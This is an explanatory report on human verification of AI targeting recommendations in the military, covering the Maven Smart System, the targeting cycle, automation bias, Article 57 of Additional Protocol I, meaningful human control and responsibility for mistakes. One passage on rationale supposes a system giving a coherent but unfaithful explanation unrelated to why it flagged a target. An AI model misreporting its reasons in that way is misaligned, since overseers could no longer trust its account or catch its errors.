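# Human verification and explained reasoning for military AI recommendations

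## What is an AI recommendation in the military, and what does verifying it mean?

Armed forces use software to sort intelligence, find possible targets and draw up plans of attack. A decision support system is software of this kind. It analyses data and proposes a decision, called a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Many laws and military policies call for a person to check a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Verifying a recommendation means examining the grounds for it well enough to be able to find it wrong. A person can easily approve a recommendation without verifying it.

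### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Decision support is older than AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the 1970s, when such systems relied on intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the simple example of a program that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. The same input always gives the same answer, and a person could check the calculation by hand. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. A person who cannot redo the calculation needs another way to check the result. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that a system described as "support" can weaken a person's judgement as well as help it.

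Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports how Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished autonomous weapons from decision support systems at a 2023 summit panel. Software in an autonomous weapon can connect data processing directly to the use of force, whereas a decision support system needs a person to turn its output into action.

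On this account, decision support and autonomous weapons could use much the same software. Image recognition that marks a tank on an analyst's screen could also guide a missile with nobody watching. The first use counts as decision support because a person judges the output before anyone acts on it, so if she approves it by reflex, the two differ little in practice.

Not everything these systems produce is a recommendation. A map of enemy positions tells a commander how things stand and leaves open what to do about it. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales who sat on the same panel, thought the difference mattered for safety. People further along can catch a mistaken detection in a satellite image, he argued, but a system that selects actions leaves much less of a human buffer. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, went through a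 range of mostly American systems and found target selection, weapons pairing and the generation of plans among the uses that officials and companies proposed. Adding estimates of harm gives four kinds of recommendation that bear on an attack:

- Target nomination, which puts forward a particular object or person for attack. Israel's Lavender system, for example, gives people a risk score and flags those who score highest.
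- Matching of weapon to target. "Use this aircraft with this bomb, because it can get there soonest."
- An estimate of civilian harm. "A strike on this building at noon would probably kill six civilians" (an invented figure).
- A course of action, which is a plan to follow: which unit attacks, from which direction and with what munitions.

Unlike the others, the estimate of harm does not strictly propose anything. But people may judge a strike acceptable because the estimate is low, or end the discussion because it is high, so a person who takes the number on trust also takes a good part of the decision on trust.

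### The Maven Smart System

The main current example is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 and first applied machine learning to drone video. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven to help strike thousands of targets.

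Maven's basic function is to bring data together. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen a good deal. Before Maven, analysts went from one disconnected system to another and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that his people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

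The user sees a map. Image-recognition models scan video and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user picks a detection, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

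CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, for instance, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000. The comparison does not show how many of the proposed targets were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones the 20 people noticed.

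Language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, onto classified networks. CSIS thinks such models added the ability to question the system in ordinary language and to look for patterns over time across thousands of separate detections. A former technical chief of the programme also said that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

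Sources disagree about how close language models come to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that Claude does not recommend targets itself, but helps the other parts of Maven work together and serves as a sophisticated interface. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Washington Post report that the system with Claude inside it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts could be true, since other parts of Maven might have produced the targets. But the BBC's sources, cited by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, described a more direct role for the models. They said that Claude and other language models helped to identify potential targets, and that the technology also helped to prepare one-page reports for superiors.

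A superior who reads one of those one-page reports is checking a summary, and if the summary leaves out the doubtful part of the evidence, she will have a hard time finding it.

The models inside Maven have also changed. The Pentagon set out to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, Emil Michael, said in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that users now had versions of ChatGPT and Grok. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries a BBC story of 5 October in which people familiar with the matter said the department had still used Claude the week before, including in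 operations against Iran. The exact date of the switch is unclear, but it matters to anyone checking the output because what users had learned about one model's mistakes may not hold for the next.

### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, often called the kill chain, runs from choosing aims and finding targets to attack and assessment. Writers divide it into steps differently. Defense One uses Shashank Joshi of The Economist's outline, which has six steps and ends when units receive their orders. Defense One adds only that Maven compresses at least some of these steps, so the right-hand column below is an inference about where each kind of recommendation would most naturally fit.

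| Step | Who does what | AI output that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A commander asks for options in a particular scenario | None |
| 2 | An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of buildings such as schools | Detections and target nominations |
| 3 | A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions | Matching of weapon to target |
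| 4 | A lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes | Estimates of civilian harm |
| 5 | Strategy and plans staff turn the database into a war plan | Courses of action |
| 6 | Operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders for the units | None, though a Maven user can order a strike from the same screen |

AI is also used to assess damage after an attack. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so the results of one round of attacks inform the next.

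A mistake at step 2 can go unnoticed in later steps. The weaponeer asks which bomb suits the building, and the planner asks where the strike fits in the campaign. Neither question would reveal that the database misidentifies the building. Several people may therefore have handled a target before the commander sees it without checking what the building is.

### Verification, approval and supervision

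Approval is the formal act of authorising a recommendation, whether or not anyone has verified it. Suppose an officer sees a yellow box around a warehouse. The label reads "weapons store", and the system ranks three aircraft that could hit it, the quickest in eleven minutes. She has the authority to decide, reads everything on the screen, and approves the strike. But the label comes from a single six-year-old database entry, and the warehouse now stores flour. She has approved the strike without verifying it, and another hour with the same screen would not have helped, because nothing on it shows that the label is out of date.

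To verify the recommendation, she would have had to look at something that could contradict the entry, such as a recent satellite image or another agency's records. Such a check is independent because it does not rely on the data or judgement it is checking. A colleague's agreement after looking at the same screen is not an independent check. Something similar seems to have happened before a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The target data did not reflect the building's separation from a military base, although the part AI played is unclear.

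A check can end in approval and still be verification, as long as the officer would have had a real chance of noticing if the recommendation had been wrong.

Official assurances are mostly about approval. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to the Reuters text in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Wood and colleagues report Israel's claim that a human operator must always approve a strike on a target that comes from Gospel, its system for finding buildings and other structures. Both assurances could be true in the case of the officer and the flour. Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned on the 2023 panel against this sort of role, in which the human becomes a spectator or a "rubber stamp".

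Supervision is looser than approval. A supervisor watches a system at work and can stop it, but does not have to approve each proposal. She is said to be "on the loop", whereas a person who must act before a proposal takes effect is "in the loop". If the person does nothing, a proposed strike goes ahead only when she is on the loop.

Decision support puts a person in the loop almost by definition, but "in the loop" describes only her place in the process, not what she checks. If she approves every recommendation, she is still in the loop even though she stops nothing. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" in this way.

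Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is right. Suppose a system makes a hundred recommendations and ten of them are wrong. An officer who approves all hundred is right ninety times, but her catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, is zero. An officer who rejects all hundred has a perfect catch rate but also rejects ninety sound recommendations. Judging how well an officer checks recommendations therefore requires knowing both her catch rate and how many sound recommendations she rejects.

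A system may help her by stating its reasons, or rationale. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies military teams of people and machines at the Dutch research organisation TNO, suggested on the panel that a system should set out the pros and cons of several actions rather than only the one with the highest score. He also wanted explanations to be short enough for a busy user to absorb. A rationale is coherent if its steps follow from its evidence, do not contradict one another and stay consistent when someone rewords the question. It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the recommendation. A system might give a coherent but unfaithful rationale, such as a tidy argument for striking the warehouse that had nothing to do with why it flagged the place. Even a faithful rationale would not have helped the officer if it only referred her back to the six-year-old entry.

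Verifying a recommendation raises three questions. What must the check achieve, legally and ethically, before anyone may rely on it? What must the system show so that a person can tell when a recommendation is wrong, not just whether it seems plausible? Is there enough time to check? Klonowska remarked that it makes a great difference whether a user has one hour or five to decide with such a system, and Davison wondered whether the law of war "sets a speed limit".

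## What do law and ethics require of the person who verifies?

The law of war requires the people who plan attacks or decide on them to verify the targets. It sets no minimum time for doing so, and its main treaty on the subject, from 1977, does not mention software. Lawyers disagree about how much of the verification a machine may do, and philosophers disagree about whether people should still verify targets if a machine made fewer mistakes.

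### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out whom and what armed forces may attack, mainly in wars between states. Switzerland is the treaty's depositary, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs publishes the text. Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital;
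- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain from an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

The article also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent, after the decision to attack, that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. This clause does not say who must act, so its natural reading is that it applies to anyone able to call off the strike. When several targets would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

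Checking that the target is military is therefore only part of the verifier's duty. The figures a Maven user sees when comparing aircraft do not show which option would hurt the fewest civilians, so an officer who simply takes the quickest option has not yet done what Article 57 requires.

Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that both makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and offers a definite military advantage if destroyed or captured "in the circumstances ruling at the time". So a building can stop being a lawful target without looking any different. In the earlier example of the flour warehouse, the label "weapons store" may have been right for years, until the last crate of weapons left.

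Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for places of worship, houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that they are not being used for military action. Both rules work only if the person who decides knows there is doubt. A yellow box with a label shows her none, even if the software found only a weak match.

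A risk score, like the one Lavender produces, at least shows that the system is not certain, but it does not settle how much doubt is acceptable. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue against a single threshold at which an attacker becomes "certain enough". In their view, a fixed threshold does not match how armed forces choose targets, and it does not make the balance underlying the law workable in practice. If they are right, designers cannot build the legal standard into a system as a fixed cut-off, such as 90 percent. Someone has to judge whether 90 percent is enough for each strike, given the target's value and who lives nearby.

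### Which states the rules bind

*Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists 174 states as party to the Protocol in June 2024. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The treaty therefore bound neither the United States nor Iran in their 2026 war.

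Customary law did bind them, so whether a state ratified the Protocol makes little difference to its duty to verify. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and accept it as law, and it then applies even to states outside the treaty. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in both the Protocol and custom, and the customary rules cover civil wars as well as wars between states. The Swedish organisation Diakonia cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law for the duty to take precautions. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, accepts that the second paragraph of Article 57 codifies custom, though he reads that paragraph very differently from the ICRC.

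The presumptions are less secure as custom. The Pentagon's law of war manual long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, until a 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Scholars also disagree about whether Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to review new weapons, reflects custom. The engineer Zena Assaad and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey acknowledge this disagreement in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) but write that Article 36 "arguably" does.

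### What is feasible, and what is reasonable

Much of Article 57 depends on the word "feasible". Queguiner, surveying the attacker's precautions for the ICRC's journal, treats feasibility as the limit on all of them. Several states explained how they understood the word when they joined the treaty. Algeria's 1989 declaration, in a collection hosted by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, ties it to the circumstances and to "the information and means available at the time". Britain's 1998 declaration similarly defines it as what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. A planning staff that has had the same building on its list for a month can feasibly check far more than a platoon commander under fire with one radio.

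Courts judge the attacker by what she could know at the time, a principle often traced to the case of Lothar Rendulic. He commanded the German army that retreated through northern Norway in 1944. Believing that Soviet forces were close behind, he drove out the people of Finnmark and ordered his troops to destroy their houses. The pursuit he feared did not come. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, though it convicted him on others. The judges held that, given the situation as it appeared to him, he could honestly have concluded that military necessity called for the destruction, even if he was mistaken.

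On its own, that standard would be easy to meet for anyone who trusts a screen, since her belief is honest. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) later required more in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), its judgment against the general whose corps shelled and sniped at Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They applied a similar test to attacks on individuals. An attacker may not target a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available to the attacker, to believe that the person is a combatant. Clothing, activity, age and sex may count as evidence.

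Under the test, a court must judge a decision on the information available when someone took it. The judges noted that the proportionality rule uses the words "expected" for harm and "anticipated" for advantage, and they cited Germany's statement of the same principle. This standard can also count against the attacker. In one shelling, half of the victims turned out to be soldiers, but the ICTY still found the attack disproportionate because excessive civilian harm was plainly to be expected when the attackers planned it.

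Galić's case did not involve software, and the court found a deliberate campaign against civilians, so it differs from that of an officer who believes a bad database entry. The test still fits her situation well. She honestly thought the warehouse held weapons. Whether she made reasonable use of the information available depends on details the story left open, such as whether she could have opened the entry and seen its date, whether she could have obtained a recent image, and whether anyone had told her that entries go out of date. Being "reasonably well-informed" probably requires knowing something about how the tool fails. If her superiors never gave her that knowledge, part of the fault is theirs.

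### Can a machine do the verifying?

The ICRC thinks that people must make legal determinations. In the opening observations of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its report on computation in military decision-making, it says commanders may use software to inform their decisions but must themselves judge whether a person or object is a lawful target. It accepts that good software could help them meet the duty to assess information from all available sources, but says that relying solely on one system's output for that judgement is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation". The ICRC wants users to be able to understand an output, challenge it, compare it with another source and disregard it.

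Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, reads the same article and finds no requirement of human judgement in it. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis to be done well, whether by a person or a machine, and that machines may one day do it as effectively as people, or more so. He would replace the "best application humanly possible" of the law with the "best application possible". He quotes Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel in 2019, who argued that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not be an end in itself. Jensen is writing about autonomous weapons, but his argument also applies to software that recommends targets. If the law does not require a person to judge a target that a weapon selects for itself, it can hardly require one to judge a target that software only proposes.

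Both sides can find support in the wording. "Those who plan or decide" are people, and Jensen agrees that the phrase includes the commanders who send an autonomous system into battle. But the article does not say how they must verify, and commanders have always relied on other people's work. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot sets out to bomb a position that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. If the pilot may rely on the cell, then an officer may arguably rely on software.

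One answer is that the cell might have done some checking itself, so the pilot relies on people who could have found the target to be wrong. The officer with the warehouse, however, relies on a system that repeats an old entry, and nobody in the chain has looked at the building. So it matters whether anyone verified the target, not whether the last person to handle it did.

An attacker who is required to do "everything feasible" must consult a second source if one is within reach and the strike can wait, whether a person or a program does the comparing. Jensen's reading would allow a machine to carry out the independent check, but the attacker still could not skip it. And since he speaks of what machines may do in the future, a commander who relies on his argument today would still have to show that her own system is good enough.

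A better machine may even raise the standard for verification, because feasibility depends on the means available. An officer with all of Maven's sources on one screen can check things that her predecessors could not. If pulling up last week's image takes two minutes, she will struggle to argue that checking it was not feasible. The same reasoning could apply to a commander who leaves a proven tool switched off, such as one that spots families in a building better than people do. It does not clearly oblige a state to buy the tool, because the usual reading of "available" covers only what the attacker already has.

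The same software can also make checking harder by proposing more targets than the staff can examine. A commander may have no time to check a moving convoy, but when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, he has chosen the pace himself, and it is hard to see why that choice should lower what the law expects of him. The ICRC refers to American army guidance that recommends "tactical patience", or slowing down, to reduce civilian casualties.

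### Does a decision support system need a weapons review?

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This rule clearly covers a rifle, but it is harder to say whether it covers a program that ranks buildings.

On a narrow reading, the program needs no legal review because it does not injure anyone. It informs a person, as a map or binoculars would, and the person then uses a weapon that lawyers have already reviewed. On a wider reading, choosing targets by algorithm is itself a method of warfare, and it can determine who dies more directly than the choice of bomb does. The wider reading seems to suit a program that nominates targets better than one that calculates an aircraft's range. The comparison with binoculars weakens as a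 person's decision depends more on the program's output.

Assaad and Dorsey take the wider view but note that a review may achieve little. They argue that Israel's Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass one, because the problem lies less in the systems' design than in how an army uses them, including the speed and scale of that use. A reviewer who asks only whether a system has any lawful use will nearly always conclude that it does.

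Assaad and Dorsey think a single review before a state deploys a system is no longer enough, because machine learning models can change afterwards. How a system is used can change too. Operators' experiments turned Project Maven from video analysis to targeting, and Assaad and Dorsey think that kind of shift calls for a new review. By the same logic, replacing the language model inside Maven should raise the question of whether another review is needed.

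A review could still help the person who later has to verify recommendations by setting conditions on the system's use. To give two invented examples, it might require a second source for any entry older than six months, or forbid using the system in a city it hasn't been tested on. But even a good review doesn't approve individual strikes, so Article 57 still applies to every recommendation the system makes.

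### Why proportionality is the hardest judgement to hand over

The proportionality rule allows an attacker to go ahead despite expecting to harm civilians, as long as the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. To apply the rule, she must estimate the harm, assess the advantage, and judge how the two compare. Software can do a fair amount of the estimating, such as calculating how far a blast will reach and how many people usually sleep in a building. Investigators can sometimes compare the estimate with what happened.

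The advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the commander's plan. A bridge matters a lot if her troops must cross the river on Thursday, but much less if the plan changes on Wednesday, and the system may have no record of that change.

The commander must then weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, but there is no common unit for comparing them. Reasonable commanders will differ on how many lives they may put at risk for a bridge, and the treaty gives no scale. This is a problem for machine learning, as the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian explains in a passage quoted by Jensen, because a system learns from precisely labelled examples, and such labels almost cannot exist for proportionality. He suggests that the vagueness may be deliberate. It leaves room for context and expert judgement, and it allows others to later challenge a commander,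 who must then defend her interpretation.

Proportionality judgments can't be tested the way target nominations can. Whether a warehouse holds weapons is a matter of fact, so one can test a system on a thousand warehouses and count its mistakes. Nobody can draw up a similar answer key for whether expected civilian harm is "excessive". A system trained on commanders' past decisions would learn to reproduce them, including any that were unlawful. Assaad and Dorsey observe that designers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and suspect that doing so is impossible.

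When senior officers set a limit on civilian deaths in advance for a machine to apply, they make the judgement without seeing the case. Supporters of automation could argue that this is more consistent, since two commanders may decide the same case differently and a tired commander may decide differently from one day to the next. But a limit applied consistently can still permit an excessive strike. Suppose the limit is ten civilian deaths for a missile launcher, and the system estimates six. The strike falls within the limit, but if the launcher left yesterday, the military advantage has gone and even six deaths would be excessive. A commander who knows the launcher has left can recognise this if she treats the limit as a ceiling and keeps asking what the strike is for.

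Jensen does not think any of this is an insurmountable legal obstacle for machines, and he may be right that no rule forbids the attempt. But his own standard, the best possible application of the law, requires a way to tell better applications from worse ones, and we largely lack one for proportionality. The ICRC's insistence on a human decision seems better founded for proportionality judgments than for identifying tanks.

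### The ethical case for a person

Even if a machine could satisfy every legal rule, some philosophers would still want a person to decide, for reasons that do not depend on treaties.

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) argues that killing in war should be done for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all. A soldier can kill a man because he is about to fire on a village. Software could select the same man as a target, but not for that reason. The ICRC likewise holds that ethical responsibilities rest on human beings as moral agents, and that armed forces must not outsource them to software.

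Others appeal to dignity. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the decision to take that life. On this view, someone should at least weigh the fact that the target is a human being, even if this doesn't change the decision. Critics reply that such consideration has always been rare in war. An artilleryman may fire at a grid reference without picturing anyone there, and the victim is no worse off for being killed by an algorithm. The reply has force, but it mostly shows that older ways of killing also fall short. With decision support, an officer who approves a name from a list in a few seconds has not considered the target's life either, so her involvement alone does not meet the requirement of dignity.

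Answerability is the most practical of these reasons. When a strike kills a family, the survivors may want to know who decided and why. A person can be made to face those questions, and others can reject the reasons she gives. Nobody can reproach a program, even if it can produce a rationale.

However, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do. They do not panic or seek revenge, and they need not shoot first to protect themselves. If a machine makes fewer mistakes, insisting on human involvement means accepting more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle, and the civilians would presumably not agree to that. Anyone who defends the principle on grounds of dignity or moral agency has to say how many additional deaths it justifies, and few seem willing to do so.

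The argument strongly supports using better machines, but it gives weaker support for removing the person who checks them. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts working alone get 100 of 1,000 target nominations wrong and the machine gets 50 wrong. If an officer reviews the machine's list and catches 20 of its mistakes, 30 remain. She can reject nominations but not add any, so her errors cannot put a new building on the list. She may reject sound nominations, though, and an enemy launcher she spares may kill people the next day. The case for removing her therefore needs evidence that she catches almost no mistakes or rejects too many sound nominations.

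Having a person verify recommendations could make things worse if commanders accept a less accurate system, or designers leave a fault in place, because "a human checks everything". If the verifier then catches few errors, civilians would be safer with a more accurate system and no verifier.

The claim that the machine errs less also needs evidence from each setting where the machine is used. A low average error rate can hide mistakes that occur together. Two analysts will often misread different images, but a fault in a shared model can recur at every site that resembles the one where it first occurred. The ICRC warns of errors that "cascade" through later functions, and of failures that testing cannot anticipate. An enemy can also learn what deceives the model and use it deliberately.

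### Meaningful human control

Many people in this debate call for "meaningful human control". Jensen quotes Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who derive the idea from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really have control. These premises rule out the two extremes but leave many cases between them undecided, and several states have complained that the idea is vague and subjective.

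In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control more exactly. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons. They set two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

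The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. One can test this by imagining different facts. The officer's army has good reason to strike weapons stores and to leave flour alone. The strike would have gone ahead if the warehouse had held weapons, but it also went ahead when the warehouse held flour. The outcome depended on the database entry rather than on what was in the building, so the condition was not met, even though a person approved the strike.

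The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The officer may well not meet this condition. She knew that she was responsible, but perhaps nobody told her that labels could be six years old. The engineer who knew this may never have thought of himself as answerable for a strike. If so, neither of them meets the condition, because each lacks part of the understanding it requires.

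Unusually, this account does not require a person in the loop. A designer or commander far from the event can have meaningful control that the person pressing the button lacks. The account is therefore a useful corrective to the habit of judging control by the number of humans involved. But it may be too permissive for targeting, because one well-informed general at headquarters could satisfy the tracing condition for thousands of strikes that nobody examined individually. Article 57 is stricter because its duty applies to each attack.

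Tracking also raises the question of whose reasons should count. The officer wants to spare the flour, but her commander may want forty strikes by evening, and a system could respond faithfully to his wishes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak of relevant moral reasons, which excludes the mere wish for a high count, but someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant, and that is what people dispute about proportionality.

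### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose now that the officer does her job properly. She finds a recent image of the warehouse showing military trucks outside, and a second agency's records agree with the label. She approves the strike, but the building turns out to hold flour, and the trucks had come to collect food. Her mistake was reasonable, and the attack was probably lawful. No individual committed a crime. Her state may choose to pay the families of the dead, but it may not owe them anything, because it is liable under the Protocol only if there was a violation.

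Most people could accept that result, at least in principle. The harder case is the officer who approved without checking. Her state may have violated the duty to take precautions, and if so the state itself would be responsible, whatever she intended. Convicting her of a war crime is much more difficult, because she thought she was attacking a weapons store. The crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to make civilians the object of the attack, according to the Case Matrix Network, which indexes the elements of international crimes and the evidence for them.

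In *Galić*, the ICTY held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly but excludes mere negligence. An officer who knew that a third of the labels were wrong, and approved strike after strike without checking, might count as reckless. One who trusted the screen was probably negligent at worst. Recklessness may not be enough under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. The Case Matrix Network draws that inference for attacks on protected buildings, and the Statute's general requirement of intent and knowledge supports the same conclusion. Perversely, an officer is safer from prosecution the less she finds out about her system's errors.

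Command responsibility partly corrects this. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Case Matrix Network's list of relevant evidence includes proof that he had the means to obtain the relevant information and failed to do so. Wilful ignorance is therefore a poor defence for a commander. But the doctrine covers only his subordinates' crimes, so he is not liable under it if the officer who trusted the screen committed none. The software's errors do not make him liable under it either, because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander with a crime of his own, such as launching an attack that he knew would be clearly excessive.

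Philosophers call a related problem the responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) asked who could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. He argued that the programmer could not predict what the weapon would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Decision support may only hide this gap. A person approved the strike, so she seems responsible, but she may have been no more able to foresee the error than Sparrow's commander.

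In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares an operator in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if she had little real control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation for which years of automation had poorly prepared them. Public accounts largely blamed pilot error. An officer who has to approve a long list of nominations, on a screen that does not show how old the nominations are, could easily be blamed in the same way.

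When delegates negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, the Swiss delegation raised a similar worry. It complained that the words "those who plan or decide" might burden junior personnel with responsibility that belonged to their superiors, and Austria, Sweden and others agreed. Most delegations wanted a single rule for every level, because even a junior officer in close combat may have to make grave decisions about civilians. The official commentary of 1987 concluded that high command therefore has a duty to instruct its personnel properly. On that reading, an army that gives its officers an unreliable tool and no training has failed in its own duty, and cannot honestly put all the blame on the officer who approved the recommendation.

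In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose that an army could close the responsibility gap by having a person of sufficiently high rank agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous system does. A general who must accept responsibility for every error would have good reason to ask for the error rate before deployment. But the general still could not foresee a particular mistake, so blaming him for it would be somewhat artificial. A government could also find a general who is willing to accept responsibility for any system.

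In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that states should pay for serious violations that autonomous weapons cause, even where no individual acted with criminal intent. If the same rule covered decision support, the families would not have to prove what an officer knew when she looked at a screen, and the state would have a financial reason to want the bad entries found. The rule would provide compensation for the family killed in the strike that followed careful verification only if states also agreed to pay for lawful mistakes.

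## What do military policies and international agreements require?

Article 57 leaves each armed force to work out how its officers should verify a target. Governments have partly filled that gap with directives, doctrine, contracts and diplomatic declarations, almost all of which call for human judgment or control in some form. But many apply only to weapons, several are not binding, and very few specify what a person must know about a recommendation before approving it.

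### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the whole department. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

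Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. American officials told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. They added that human judgment need not mean manual control. On that reading, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without seeing any of the targets it then attacks.

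The directive also requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the consequences of a failure. An engineer who can explain the system to an investigator would seem to satisfy this requirement. For operators, the directive requires screens that are easy to understand, report the system's status, and make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. Screens could meet these requirements without showing the operator why the system picked out one truck rather than another.

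Probably none of this covers Maven, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Its glossary mentions software that points out or ranks possible targets for an operator, but as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive could therefore cover a detection made by a drone's own software but not the same detection shown on a screen at headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

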